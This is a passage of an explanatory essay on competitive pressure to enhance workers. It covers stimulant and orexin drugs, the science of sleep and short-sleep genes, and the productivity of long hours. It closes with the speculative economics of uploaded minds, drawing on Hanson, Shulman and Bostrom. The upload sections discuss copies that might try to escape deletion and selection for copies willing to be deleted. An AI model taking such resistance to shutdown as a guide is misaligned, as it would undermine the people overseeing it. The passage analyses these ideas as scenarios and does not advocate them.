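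The averages don't show that people whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to be worse than average on each drug, and vice versa. If that carries over to professional work, the people with most to lose from these drugs are those who are already good at their jobs. It may not, because the study tested a single dose on an artificial puzzle. But tax planning also involves choosing the best combination from a great many, and being systematic helps.

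A drug that raises effort and lowers quality could still win the lawyer her partnership, because firms can count hours more easily than they can judge advice. Suppose the partners reward hours, and when both lawyers enhance, their advice to clients gets slightly worse, so the pool of fees shrinks from 10 to 9. Each lawyer then ends up with 2.5, less than in the purely positional race. So competition doesn't necessarily select for people who do the job better if the people handing out rewards measure something else.

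A race doesn't require a drug that works, either. Roberts and colleagues note that users believe in these drugs more than the evidence warrants. If both lawyers believe that a useless pill gives a decisive advantage, both pay 2 for it, split the same fees and end up with 3. Either lawyer would lose nothing by stopping, but she won't stop while she thinks the pill keeps her from falling behind.

The case for a real advantage is stronger when people are already short of sleep. *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* reports a trial in which eleven military student pilots stayed awake for 24 hours twice, once on modafinil and once on a placebo. They did better on a vigilance test at two and four in the morning when they had taken modafinil. Military aviation officially regulates this use of the drug. The gain is productive if it prevents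 a crash and positional if it helps a pilot outlast an enemy who has also taken the drug. However, the review *Sleep deprivation* warns that repeated doses may not stop performance from declining over a long period without sleep, and may make people overconfident. Modafinil postpones sleep without replacing it. Newer drugs that act on orexin, a brain chemical that sustains wakefulness, would have to do more than postpone sleep to give the lawyer's colleagues their four-hour nights.

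### Traits that people would rather keep

Someone who takes a drug for one purpose may change in other ways. Kappes and colleagues gave 151 healthy adults methylphenidate, atomoxetine (another attention drug) or a placebo. Each participant then rolled a die 25 times under a cup and reported the results. Half the numbers paid £1. Nobody else could see the die, but a group that reports far more than 50% winning rolls must include liars. The methylphenidate group lied less than the placebo group. In a separate survey, people who used such drugs had little idea that this might happen. More honesty is a welcome side effect, but the participants hadn't chosen it, and a drug could as easily change such a trait for the worse.

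People seem to care which traits they change. Riis and colleagues asked healthy young people about pills for a range of traits, and found that the more fundamental people thought a trait was to personal identity, the less willing they were to take a pill for it. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the traits from the least fundamental, such as reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness, to the most, such as self-confidence, empathy and kindness. Robin Hanson concluded, in Overcoming Bias' *Improved Cores Unwanted*, that few people want to improve the core of who they are. A reply on the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2009) pointed out that respondents could answer "I wish I was better at this, but I would not take a pill". Someone who chose that answer might be glad to become kinder by some other route.

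A larger follow-up had mixed results. In *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair*, Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues (2018) asked 894 people about an imaginary brain stimulator that could enhance a trait or repair it after an injury, with no side effects. Half answered for themselves and half for other people. Overall, respondents were as willing to alter core traits as peripheral ones, which the researchers had not predicted. But according to the study's statistical model, people answering for others were more willing to alter core traits than peripheral ones, by about 0.18 points on a five-point scale, while people answering for themselves were less willing, by about 0.17. So the reluctance that Riis and colleagues found reappears when people decide for themselves, but it is small.

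For now, this reluctance rarely interferes with competition. Medaglia and colleagues observe that the peripheral traits include memory and concentration, which a performance-based economy rewards. People are most willing to change roughly the traits employers would most like to improve. The reluctance offers some protection to kindness and empathy, but very little to sleep, because wakefulness ranks near the bottom of the list.

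The use of mood-altering drugs suggests that this protection is weak even for traits people rank as highly fundamental. In a representative survey of 1,128 German adults, Milin and colleagues found that 2.2% had taken prescription stimulants without medical need in the past year, while 10.6% had taken prescription drugs that act on emotion, such as antidepressants, beta blockers and tranquillisers. Nearly five times as many people had taken something for mood as for concentration, even though mood ranks well above concentration on the list of fundamental traits. Many of them were probably trying to get back to normal rather than improve on it, and respondents in Medaglia's study were much more willing to repair a trait than to enhance it. But a person under enough strain at work can describe almost any change as a repair.

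How a pill is described affects which traits people are willing to change with it. When Riis and colleagues wrote advertising slogans that presented a pill as enabling a person's true self, instead of enhancing it, people became as willing to change a fundamental trait as a less fundamental one, and an employer could write similar slogans.

None of these respondents stood to lose anything by refusing. A penalty for refusing could change their answers, as it changes the lawyer's choice in the game. Suppose that by enhancing she would lose a trait worth 1.5 to her. If her rival has enhanced, copying him now leaves her with 1.5 instead of 3, so she refuses and gets 2. But if her firm can legally dismiss anyone who refuses, and does so, refusing leaves her with nothing. She then gives in, although she values the trait as much as before. She would refuse only if she valued it at more than 3.

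*The ethical, legal and social issues of neuroergonomics in the workplace* (Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf, 2026) predicts that workers will face pressure to alter themselves as devices that monitor and stimulate the brain reach workplaces. Employers might require the devices, and even if they don't, workers might feel compelled to keep up with enhanced colleagues, robots or AI systems. The paper also cites a Japanese survey in which about 20% of people were willing to use enhancement technologies themselves, and 80% were content for others to do so. If those answers are sincere, an employer could hire from the willing fifth without having to overcome anyone's reluctance, and most of the others would see no reason to object until they needed a job themselves.

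## Can the human need for sleep be reduced or removed?

The lawyer's colleagues sleep four hours a night. If they used to sleep eight, their treatment has given them four more waking hours a day, and if they spend all of that time working, a ten-hour workday becomes a fourteen-hour one. None of the drugs that students and doctors now take gives an advantage nearly as large. If a safe treatment of this kind existed, sleep would probably be one of the first things people gave up under competitive pressure, since they are more willing to alter their wakefulness than most other traits.

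A treatment could have any of three aims, which people often confuse. It could mask sleepiness, so that people feel alert and don't nod off, whether or not they think any better. It could restore performance, bringing back some of the speed, accuracy or memory lost by staying up, at least for a few hours. Or it could lower the need for sleep, so that someone can sleep less every night for years without losing anything. Only a lower need would give the colleagues what they have in the story. One sign of it would be a smaller rebound, the longer and deeper sleep that normally follows a night of too little.

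People can't easily tell whether they need less sleep or have merely stopped noticing that they lack it. For *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (2003), Hans Van Dongen and colleagues had 48 healthy adults live in a laboratory. Some spent eight, six or four hours in bed each night for two weeks, and others went three nights without any sleep. In the six-hour and four-hour groups, attention lapsed more often as the days passed, and by the end these groups did as badly on some tests as people who had been awake for up to two nights. But their ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first and then barely changed.

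Van Dongen and colleagues calculated that lapses in attention accumulated with every hour awake beyond about 15.8 in a day, which implies an average need of a little over eight hours' sleep. Someone who slept four hours a night would accumulate 58 excess waking hours in two weeks. A treatment that eliminated this sleep debt, rather than masking its effects, would have to do whatever the missing sleep would have done.

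### What sleep does

Louis Ptáček, a neurologist who helped find several genes linked to short sleep, told Knowable Magazine that "we don't understand what sleep is, let alone what it's for". In *The new science of sleep*, Sharon, Ben Simon and colleagues (2024) argue that sleep has many functions, including DNA repair. Breaks build up in the DNA of neurons during waking, and the cells repair them rapidly during sleep. Lost sleep also disturbs gut bacteria. When researchers transplanted gut bacteria from sleep-deprived people into well-rested mice, the mice developed inflammation, including in their brains.

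Many experiments suggest that sleep helps people retain what they learned during the day, but it is less clear which part of sleep does this, or whether all of it is necessary. *Total Wake* (Panchin and Kovalzon, 2021) describes people who had little or no REM sleep, the phase with rapid eye movements and the most vivid dreams. One man with a shrapnel wound to the brain had about six minutes of REM sleep a night, instead of the usual hour and a half or more, yet he finished his education and became a lawyer and a painter. Many people taking antidepressants that suppress REM sleep have also gone without it for years with no noticeable harm to their thinking. These cases are evidence that some people can learn with little or no REM sleep, but they don't show that anyone can do without the other phases, which make up most of the night.

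According to a second theory, Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli's synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, learning strengthens the connections between neurons during the day, which uses energy and leaves less room for new learning. Sleep then weakens these connections overall but keeps the differences in strength that store what was learned. Other researchers object that sleep strengthens some connections too.

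Another theory is that sleep cleans the brain. Panchin and Kovalzon find reasonable evidence that fluid flushes waste out during non-REM sleep. The slow, synchronised activity of deep sleep makes blood vessels widen and narrow, and because the skull can't expand, this pushes fluid through the tissue. A waking brain can't produce that activity, which would explain why the cleaning has to happen during sleep. But Nicholas Franks and colleagues at Imperial College London reported in 2024 that a dye cleared from the brains of mice more slowly during sleep than during waking, and researchers still disagree about how to reconcile the results.

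Other biologists are looking for something that builds up during waking and makes sleep necessary. *Sleep prevents brain phosphoproteome disruption to safeguard survival* compares sleep-deprived mice with a mutant strain called *Sleepy*, which spends about a quarter less time awake than ordinary mice. In both, many of the same brain proteins carry extra phosphate groups, chemical tags that alter how a protein behaves. The *Sleepy* mutation is in *Sik3*, a gene for an enzyme that attaches such tags. If sleep is needed to remove the tags, a drug might in principle remove them instead, but the tags may only be a by-product of some other need.

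An upload's need for sleep would depend on which of these theories is right. Software has no waste proteins to flush or DNA to mend, but an upload that learned by strengthening its simulated connections might still need some process to weaken them again. A faithful copy of a tired brain would also presumably feel tired. The upload's operator could look for the weakening process and try to run it faster, which nobody can do with a living brain.

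### People who seem to need less

Some people appear to thrive on four to six hours of sleep a night, and the trait runs in families. Panchin and Kovalzon describe how it was linked to particular genes. Two members of one family, who woke extremely early, had a mutation in the gene *DEC2*. In another family, people with a mutation in *ADRB1* had slept little all their lives and felt rested. *A Rare Mutation of β1-Adrenergic Receptor Affects Sleep/Wake Behaviors* (2019) reports that this mutation makes a receptor for noradrenaline less stable and weakens its signal. Two people with a mutation in *NPSR1* said they did best on 4.3 and 5.5 hours. Two other families each had a different mutation in *GRM1*. Mice bred with these mutations also slept less.

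Chen, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The SIK3-N783Y mutation is associated with the human natural short sleep trait*, added *SIK3* to the genes linked to short sleep. It is the human version of the gene behind the *Sleepy* mice, so different mutations in the same gene can apparently lengthen sleep or shorten it. The carrier they studied was a healthy 70-year-old woman who said she needed only three hours of sleep a night. According to The Jerusalem Post, a movement recorder measured an average of 6.3 hours. Live Science's *Rare genetic mutation lets some people thrive on just 4 hours* reports that mice with the mutation slept about 31 minutes less than other mice, and 54 minutes less after the researchers had kept them awake. Thirty-one minutes is about 4% of the roughly twelve hours that mice normally sleep. The researchers suggested the effect may look small because mice sleep in fragments,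 or because their strain was inbred.

These mutations might work by strengthening the drive to stay awake. *DEC2 modulates orexin expression and regulates sleep* reports that mice with the human *DEC2* mutation make more of the precursor of orexin, a chemical that promotes wakefulness, and that a drug blocking orexin partly reversed their extra activity. But if the mutation only kept people awake, they should build up a bigger sleep debt and sleep longer later. Sharon and colleagues describe a pair of non-identical twins, only one of whom carried a *DEC2* mutation. After 38 hours awake, the carrier had half as many lapses of attention as the other twin and then slept an hour and a half less. The carrier's deep sleep also had stronger slow waves, so they suggest that it may do the same work in less time. That would mean the carrier needs less sleep, though the evidence comes from one pair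 of twins.

All these discoveries share a weakness. The researchers looked for mutations in people who slept unusually little, so they were unlikely to find carriers who slept normally. In *The impact of Mendelian sleep and circadian genetic variants*, Weedon, Jones and colleagues (2022) instead searched for carriers in the genetic data of 191,929 people, most of them in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and then checked how long those carriers slept. The table compares their results with the original ones. Non-carriers in UK Biobank reported sleeping an average of 7.2 hours.

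| Gene | Sleep in the families first studied | How much less the mutant mice slept | Carriers in UK Biobank and their average sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DEC2* | 6.25 hours | about 1 hour | 10 carriers, 7.3 hours |
| *ADRB1* | 4 to 6 hours | 55 minutes | 69 carriers, 7.1 hours |
| *NPSR1* | 4.3 and 5.5 hours | 71 minutes | none found |
| *GRM1* (two mutations) | 4 to 6 hours | about 25 minutes | 67 carriers, 7.1 hours; 3 carriers, 8.0 hours |

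The figures for *ADRB1* are the most informative. Six hours of sleep or less was reported by 23.2% of carriers and 23.7% of non-carriers, and no carrier reported four hours or less. The 95% confidence interval for the carriers' average runs from 6.9 to 7.3 hours. If some carriers slept five hours and the rest slept like everyone else, even an average of 6.9 hours, the bottom of the interval, would mean that only about one in seven carriers were short sleepers. The figures also leave little room for a smaller effect on every carrier. If the mutation shortened human sleep by the same proportion as in mice, carriers would average about 6.65 hours, which is below the interval.

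The participants reported their own sleep, and the woman with the *SIK3* mutation was wrong about hers by more than three hours. But such errors could hide a large difference between carriers and non-carriers only if the two groups erred in different directions. A more likely explanation is that the short-sleeping families share other genes or habits, and that the known mutations do little without them. There was a similar discrepancy for a variant of *PER3*, a gene that affects when people sleep. The published estimate was that the variant moved sleep 4.2 hours earlier, but Weedon and colleagues found a shift of only about eight minutes in UK Biobank.

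Natural short sleepers may well exist, but nobody yet knows what makes them so, and editing *ADRB1* would be unlikely to turn someone into one. It is also uncertain whether they escape the harms of short sleep. Sharon and colleagues point out that no study has followed natural short sleepers over time to see whether they live as long as other people. Fruit flies with a mutation called *Shaker* sleep less than normal and die sooner. The coworkers in the story take a treatment that does them no harm, but researchers would need decades to establish that a real treatment was harmless.

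### Drugs that hold sleep off

Orexin comes from a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain. These neurons connect to the centres that release histamine, noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine, which help keep the rest of the brain awake. Their steady signal stops the brain from falling asleep at the wrong moment. Alzahrani and Harbi (2026), in *Orexin-2 Receptor Agonists in Narcolepsy*, explain that most people with narcolepsy type 1 have lost nearly all their orexin neurons. They fall asleep during the day and may suddenly lose control of their muscles while awake. The receptors that orexin acts on still work, so a drug that activates one of them, the orexin-2 receptor, can replace the missing signal. In a healthy person, such a drug adds to the existing signal.

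The idea of giving orexin to healthy people came from military research. In the early 2000s DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a programme to keep troops effective through days without sleep. It funded experiments in which Samuel Deadwyler and colleagues gave orexin to sleep-deprived monkeys, sometimes as a nasal spray, and the monkeys did better on memory tests. The programme did not produce a substitute for sleep.

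Drug companies have since made small molecules that activate the receptor more reliably than orexin itself. *Orexin 2 receptor-selective agonist danavorexton (TAK-925) promotes wakefulness in non-human primates* (2023) also describes a trial in 18 healthy, sleep-deprived men. They took the Maintenance of Wakefulness Test, in which people recline in a dim room with nothing to do and try not to fall asleep. They stayed awake for an average of 9.2 minutes on a placebo, 21.4 minutes during an infusion of danavorexton at the lower dose, and 31.8 minutes at the higher dose. They also felt less sleepy on danavorexton. The researchers included 300 mg of modafinil to check that the trial could detect a drug known to work, and it also beat the placebo.

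An infusion would be impractical for a lawyer, but the same company, Takeda, also makes oveporexton, which is a pill. NeurologyLive's *Takeda’s TAK-861 Shows Promise in Improving Wakefulness in Phase 1 Trial* describes a trial in which eleven healthy men stayed up all night, taking one dose at 11 p.m. and another at 3 a.m. In the same test, they stayed awake 17.8 minutes longer than on a placebo when they took 20 mg over the night, and 19.1 minutes longer when they took 40 mg. Most of them stayed awake through all four 40-minute sessions on the drug, while only one did so on the placebo. These nightly totals are five and ten times the most that patients may now take in a day.

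These effects are strong, but both trials mainly measured whether tired men could stay awake in a dull room. Masking sleepiness in this way is useful to a night watchman, but a lawyer working at three in the morning also has to notice the flaw in a contract. The closest evidence that an orexin drug would help with that kind of work comes from an eight-week trial of oveporexton, in which narcolepsy patients' attention and memory improved. Alzahrani and Harbi note that the trial was not designed to test thinking, and that the patients may have done better only because they were less sleepy. The reported results for healthy men also omit how long they slept the following night, which is the first thing to check for a drug that might reduce the need for sleep.

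The FDA approved oveporexton, under the name Orzeyful, for adults with narcolepsy type 1 on 5 August 2026. In the two main trials, which had 273 patients in total, those on the drug stayed awake 14 to 20 minutes longer than those on a placebo. Alzahrani and Harbi report that 55% to 60% of patients on the drug had insomnia, compared with 1% on the placebo. Most of these cases cleared up within a week, but about 17% continued until the trials ended. More than half of the patients on the drug had to urinate more often.

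The insomnia more likely means that the patients wanted to sleep and couldn't than that they needed less sleep. Someone who needed less sleep would go to bed later or wake earlier, feel rested, and have no reason to complain. Half of the drug is still in the body after about 23 hours, so even an early dose may disturb sleep that night.

If healthy people start taking the drug to work longer, its potential for abuse will matter more. In one study, recreational stimulant users liked high doses of oveporexton more than a placebo, and about as much as phentermine, a stimulant used for weight loss, or less. At most 4.2% of exposures to oveporexton produced euphoria, a rate close to phentermine's. Researchers who monitored 277 people after repeated doses saw little sign of withdrawal. Park (2026), in *FDA Approves First Drug to Treat a Cause of Narcolepsy*, reports that Takeda's chief executive,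 Julie Kim, expected US regulators to put the drug in schedule IV, the category for drugs with a low risk of dependence. In August the trade journal AJMC (2026) reported that the decision was due within 90 days of approval. Modafinil is also in schedule IV, and people still use it at work.

Takeda is also testing a drug for people who are excessively sleepy despite having normal orexin levels. Kim says doctors could give it in higher doses than Orzeyful, and mentions jet lag as a possible later use for such drugs. Another company, Centessa, has begun a first trial in healthy adults that includes a period of sleep deprivation. Companies are moving from patients who lack orexin towards people who are merely tired, though none of this proves that an orexin drug can replace sleep.

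The most direct test so far of whether orexin lowers the need for sleep was an amateur experiment. On certain nights, three people cut their sleep from their usual 7 to 7.5 hours to between 5 and 5.5. The next morning each took either 100 micrograms of orexin or sterile water through the nose, in random order and without knowing which. They then compared how long they slept the following night, since a lower need for sleep should have meant less catching up. They slept 8.6 hours after orexin and 8.3 after water, a difference well within chance and in the wrong direction. Their reaction times and memory scores did not differ significantly either.

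The null result is weak evidence. A tracker lost one participant's sleep data, leaving only 17 nights of each kind, and the participants stopped early because the sleep loss was too unpleasant. The dose may have been a tenth or less of what they needed, and they could not check whether the orexin had broken down in storage. They had put the chance of a null result at about 60%. Still, they measured the rebound, and a drug company could do the same in a larger trial with a better drug.

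### Why evolution left people sleeping

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose a test for any enhancement. If the change would be an improvement, why have people not already evolved that way? The question is sensible because the human body is complicated and evolution has had a long time to adjust it. They accept three kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed, so that a trait whose drawbacks once outweighed its benefits is now worth having. People may want something other than descendants, which are what evolution favours. Or evolution may have been unable to make the change.

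The best hope for sleeping less is that living conditions have changed since human sleep evolved. Staying awake uses more energy than sleeping, and food was scarce for most of human history. Few people in rich countries would now mind eating a little more. Darkness also used to make the night dangerous and largely useless for finding food, but electric light has changed that. If human ancestors slept eight hours only to save energy and avoid danger, people today could probably sleep less without harm.

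Different aims might also justify some reduction in sleep, if the lawyer wants the partnership more than she wants children. But this holds only where sleep serves purposes she doesn't share. Sleep also supports memory and heart health, which she wants at least as much as any hunter-gatherer did.

Natural selection could surely have shortened sleep if that had been an overall advantage. Panchin and Kovalzon describe an experiment in which researchers bred fruit flies for long or short sleep. After thirteen generations, the long sleepers slept nearly 18 hours a day and the short sleepers about three, with no apparent effect on how long they lived. So either sleep did something valuable for the flies' wild ancestors, or more time awake brought them too little to be worth the risk.

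Bostrom and Sandberg apply their test to modafinil and note that sleep does more than save energy. If its other functions explain why people don't sleep less, cutting sleep may have worse side effects than a larger appetite. The case for less sleep therefore depends on what sleep is for, which biologists have not settled. Panchin and Kovalzon describe two hypotheses. Under the first, sleep performs some vital function, and anyone who wants to shorten it must first identify that function and build a "sleep prosthesis" to perform it. Under the second, sleep is mainly a way of keeping animals still when activity wouldn't benefit them, and researchers could reduce the drive to sleep without harm.

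They seem to favor the second hypothesis and cite some striking cases. The French sleep researcher Michel Jouvet described a patient with the rare Morvan syndrome who went about four months with practically no sleep while instruments monitored him continuously. He read newspapers, made plans and won at cards, and had no rebound sleep. In another study, a few of 1,366 fruit flies slept less than 15 minutes a day. Flies that researchers kept awake for almost their whole lives died no sooner than others.

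However, Allan Rechtschaffen and colleagues kept rats awake until they died, while control rats that received the same disturbances but could still sleep survived. Panchin and Kovalzon reply that most such results come from a few research groups, and that pigeons survived the same treatment. But Jouvet's patient is a single case, and none of the twenty or so other recorded cases matches Jouvet's description. Findings in flies also may not apply to people who do complex work such as law.

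Dolphins are perhaps the best evidence that mammals need at least some sleep. They have to keep surfacing to breathe, so an ordinary night's sleep would be dangerous for them. Yet evolution has not eliminated their sleep, which suggests that sleep does more than keep an animal still. Throughout their lives, dolphins sleep with one half of the brain at a time. They do without REM sleep, though, which suggests that parts of sleep may be dispensable.

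Drugs have therefore clearly achieved only one of the three aims, masking sleepiness. Modafinil also restores some performance, as it did for the student pilots, but perhaps only for a short time. No treatment has lowered a healthy person's need for sleep. Until one does, most of a night's sleep probably improves later work enough to make up for the time it takes, and a rival who skips it should eventually do worse work.

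It is less clear whether she would also lose business. Van Dongen's volunteers hardly noticed their own decline, and a drug that makes people feel alert would remove what little warning they had. The law limits the hours of pilots and lorry drivers partly because tired people are bad at judging how tired they are. A firm that rewards long hours won't notice the decline either until the mistakes come to light, which can take years with a tax opinion.

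## Is leisure only a cost, and would an uploaded mind still need it?

If the lawyer refuses the sleep treatment, she could still compete by working evenings and weekends. An hour of leisure is an hour she doesn't work, but it may make up for some or all of that lost work by making her other hours more productive.

The best-known evidence on this comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. In 1914 the government suspended its limits on working hours, and men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week. A government committee on the workers' health had investigators record their hours and output. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reanalysed these records, including 122 weekly observations on four groups of workers, most of them women.

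Up to about 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Beyond that, each additional hour added less than the one before, and output peaked at about 63 hours. The workers made roughly as much in 56 hours as in 70. When they had no day off, they made about 10% less than in other weeks with the same number of working hours. Pencavel's estimates imply that six eight-hour days produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days.

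Pencavel admits that so few observations may seem almost anecdotal. The figures may understate the harm, because workers who became ill from long hours were at home and so missing from the data. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), he also examines whether people who haven't recovered from one long week do worse in the next.

Even so, these results support less leisure than they seem to. On Pencavel's curve, the output from an additional hour falls steadily from its full amount at 49 hours to nothing at 63, so those 14 hours produce as much as seven ordinary ones. Someone who works 63 hours therefore produces about 14% more than someone who works 49. A competitor who cares only about output would work 63 hours, keeping the day off but giving up 14 hours of other leisure.

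The lawyer's firm benefits from her leisure only because it helps her recover, and recovery needn't be enjoyable. If an hour alone in a dark room restored her as well as a long dinner with friends, the firm would have no reason to prefer the dinner.

Machining shells is not much like office work such as drafting tax opinions. Collewet and Sauermann's *Working Hours and Productivity* (2017) compared each call-centre agent's performance on days when the central schedule called for longer or shorter hours. This avoids confusing the effect of long hours with differences between the people who work them. According to a summary by IZA, a labour research institute, a 1% longer shift produced only 0.9% more calls. Fatigue evidently mattered even though most of the agents were part-time. But an agent who worked 10% longer would still handle about 9% more calls, and the quality of service rose slightly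 with hours.

Some firms do well on shorter hours. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* reports that 90% of 141 companies kept a four-day week after trying it for six months. But companies that join such a trial probably expect to cope, and six months gives rivals little time to exploit any loss of output. *AI and the Extended Workday*, by Jiang, Park and colleagues, however, found in American time diaries from 2004 to 2023 that people whose jobs were more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure, especially in competitive markets. The paper mainly attributes this to AI having mostly complemented these workers instead of replacing them. If AI makes an hour of their work more valuable, they give up more by taking an hour off.

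### Saving a rested mind

An upload's operator would have a cheaper way to get a rested worker. If the lawyer were an upload, her operator could save the state of her mind at half past nine on the Monday after a holiday. When a task arrived, the operator could start a copy from that state, let it work for an hour and delete it. The next task would go to a new copy, which would also believe it was Monday morning and feel just as fresh. Pausing a tired upload would not help, because it would be just as tired when it restarted.

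Carl Shulman described this procedure in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which he wrote as a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He suggests that it might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. For longer tasks, the operator could let a copy absorb the necessary information, save that copy, and start further copies from the saved version.

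How much the operator gains depends on how long each copy needs to learn what the previous one did. Suppose the lawyer produces one unit of work in her first hour, and her hourly output then falls by 0.04 units every hour. Her hardware can run one mind 24 hours a day. If she works for ten of those hours and spends the rest on sleep and leisure, she produces 8.2 units. The table compares this with the output of successive copies that fill the whole day, after subtracting the time each spends on its handover.

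| How the operator uses 24 hours of computing | Output |
|---|---|
| One upload that works ten hours and rests for fourteen | 8.2 |
| 24 one-hour copies, each with a 10-minute handover | 20.0 |
| 24 one-hour copies, each with a 40-minute handover | 8.0 |
| Three eight-hour copies, each with a 40-minute handover | 18.6 |

With short handovers, the copies produce 2.4 times as much as the upload that rests. Long handovers erase the advantage of hourly copies, but the operator can recover most of it by letting each copy work for eight hours. Those copies get tired, but they are replaced before the evening, when they would have stopped to recover.

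Unlike the hourly copies, the upload that rests remembers yesterday, an advantage not included in the table. If this made her 0.1% more productive each day, she would overtake the hourly copies after about two and a half years. But the operator could let one upload in a hundred live normally and learn, then make new copies from her. The others would gain her experience for about 1% of the computing. She would probably need leisure, but even plenty of it would take very little computing per copy.

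Some people have found this prospect attractive. In a mailing-list thread called *Uploading: End of the mundane*, Hanson (1998) quoted Joe Jenkins, who imagined coming back from a two-week holiday to 1,000 hours of work. A hundred copies do ten hours each, leave notes on what they learned and voluntarily end, while the original packs for another holiday. The original's life is almost all leisure. But if the holiday takes 336 hours of computing, a rival who skips it needs about 25% less computing for the same work. The holiday would survive competition only if far more work were done per holiday. With 100,000 hours of work per holiday, a rival would save only 0.3% by skipping it, but the copies would work about 300 hours for each hour of holiday.

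### How much leisure Hanson expects

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives the most detailed account of such an economy. Hanson applies standard economics to a world where uploads are cheap to make and markets are competitive and lightly regulated. In his scenario, employers can train one upload and copy it a million times, so they choose the originals very carefully. Most wages go to copies of about 1,000 people, who are as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medallists or heads of state. Competition among these copies drives almost all wages down to within a factor of about four of hardware costs.

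Hanson expects these uploads to be workaholics, working perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it and spending their leisure in very beautiful virtual surroundings. They can afford this leisure because wages needn't fall all the way to the cost of hardware. An upload that works half the time can cover its computing costs if an hour's work pays for two hours of computing.

But copies he calls "spurs" do most of the work. They start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire by its close, and many of their tasks take about an hour. He estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, which is close to the advantage in the table. Suppose spurs did four-fifths of the work, and a lasting upload had four hours of leisure after its twelve hours of work. Leisure would then make up a quarter of the lasting upload's waking life, but only about 6% of the waking hours of all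 uploads, including spurs.

Whether this is a loss to the spurs depends partly on how they view their own ending. Hanson thinks an upload would see it as forgetting an afternoon, not as dying. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes his view that deleting a copy a few hours old is usually "a rather small loss", to which the reviewer responds, "Really?" A spur would at least remember past evenings of leisure. It is unclear whether its life would be good or whether it could earn more than subsistence.

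One of Hanson's premises now looks doubtful. He assumed that when uploads arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities, so demand for uploads' labour would stay high for a long time. But AI agents already carry out whole professional tasks, while the most complete brain models are of flies. If uploads arrive late, other AI may do the same work for less.

### What copying can do without editing

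Hanson expects uploads to stay recognisably human because copying a brain takes much less understanding than redesigning one. He told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that engineers copying a brain would need to know how each type of cell processes signals, but not why the whole arrangement works. Uploads would inherit the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans, and most human desires with it, "even when those desires are no longer functional". He thinks a limited set of tweaks might weaken an upload's interest in art, sex or parenting, but would be unlikely to remove any major human capacity.

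This argument gives much stronger reason to expect the desire for leisure to survive than to expect leisure itself to survive. In the table, the operator never alters the lawyer's mind. Each copy wants an evening off as much as she did, but none of them gets one. Cheap copying and the power to delete or reset the copies are enough to make most rest unprofitable. To get workers with no desire for rest, an operator would have to edit their minds or find people who already felt that way.

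The economist Bryan Caplan thinks such people would be easy to find. On Econlib (2016), he asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life. With billions of people to choose from and only about a thousand needed, employers could select for very unusual combinations of traits. Caplan (2016) also expects most uploads to be effectively slaves, because neither people nor legal systems would regard them as human. Hanson replies that slavery is possible but that low wages would remove most of the profit in owning slaves. Low profits would not, however, protect uploads from an owner who has already paid for them.

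Hanson infers from the traits of productive people today that uploads would tend to be married, religious, extraverted and agreeable, which doesn't sound robot-like. However, some of these traits may help people work by helping them recover. A happy marriage could make a surgeon better at her job by helping her recover between shifts, but a copy that lasts an hour has no time off. Caplan's objection seems strongest for short, solitary tasks and weaker for work in lasting teams, where being good company makes a worker more useful.

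### Selecting for copies that accept their end

Shulman argues that competition would also favour uploads that are willing to be deleted. A copy that cares mainly about itself would rather escape than let the operator delete it at the end of the hour. He calls a group of related uploads a "superorganism" if its members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let such a group outbid uploads that insisted on surviving.

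This could start without any editing, because some people already hold suitable views. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He notes that the survey did not cover ending one copy while others carry on, which a superorganism's members would have to accept. A soldier's willingness to die for her country might also be enough, if she knew that other copies of her would take up her commitments.

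Superorganisms would also make it easier to edit uploaded minds. An operator could give thousands of willing copies different training, or alter their software to mimic drugs or brain surgery, then keep the best copies and delete the others. Shulman expects most alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might raise productivity. This weakens Hanson's argument, because trial and error can improve a mind that nobody understands, much as evolution did.

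The search could be fast. Suppose one random change in 10,000 raised output by 1%, a rate invented for illustration, and each change took a week to test. Then 10,000 copies working in parallel would find about one improvement a week, and seventy improvements would double output if they could all be combined. At 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson considers typical for uploads, seventy weeks of testing would take about twelve hours. However, many changes that help separately might interfere with one another. Slow side effects would normally be another obstacle, since a week's test can't detect a change that causes madness after a year, but they would hardly matter to an employer whose copies each last an hour.

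Shulman fears that competition could force uploads to adopt even changes that risk insanity or alter their values. But he thinks superorganisms might be able to stop the competition. Copies restarted from the same saved state would keep the same loyalties, so rival groups could send joint teams of inspectors to enforce a treaty on copying or editing. A dictator could use the same method to keep a police force loyal.

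### Whether the work would be enjoyable

The loss of leisure would matter less if uploads enjoyed their work. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns against judging whether they would by imagining how a human would feel in their place. Owners could adjust an upload's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. If they cared only about returns, they would choose whichever mood produced the most work.

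Nobody knows which mood that is. People worldwide rate their happiness at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, which might suggest that moderate happiness helps people function. Bostrom suggests that cheerfulness may instead have spread because it showed others in the group that someone was healthy and doing well, a signal an upload might not need. An anxious determination to avoid mistakes could be more productive in most jobs. But so could "joyful eagerness", in which case he thinks life in an economy of uploads might be close to paradise. His earlier scenario of all work and no fun assumes that the most competitive work would be drudgery, which is only one possibility.

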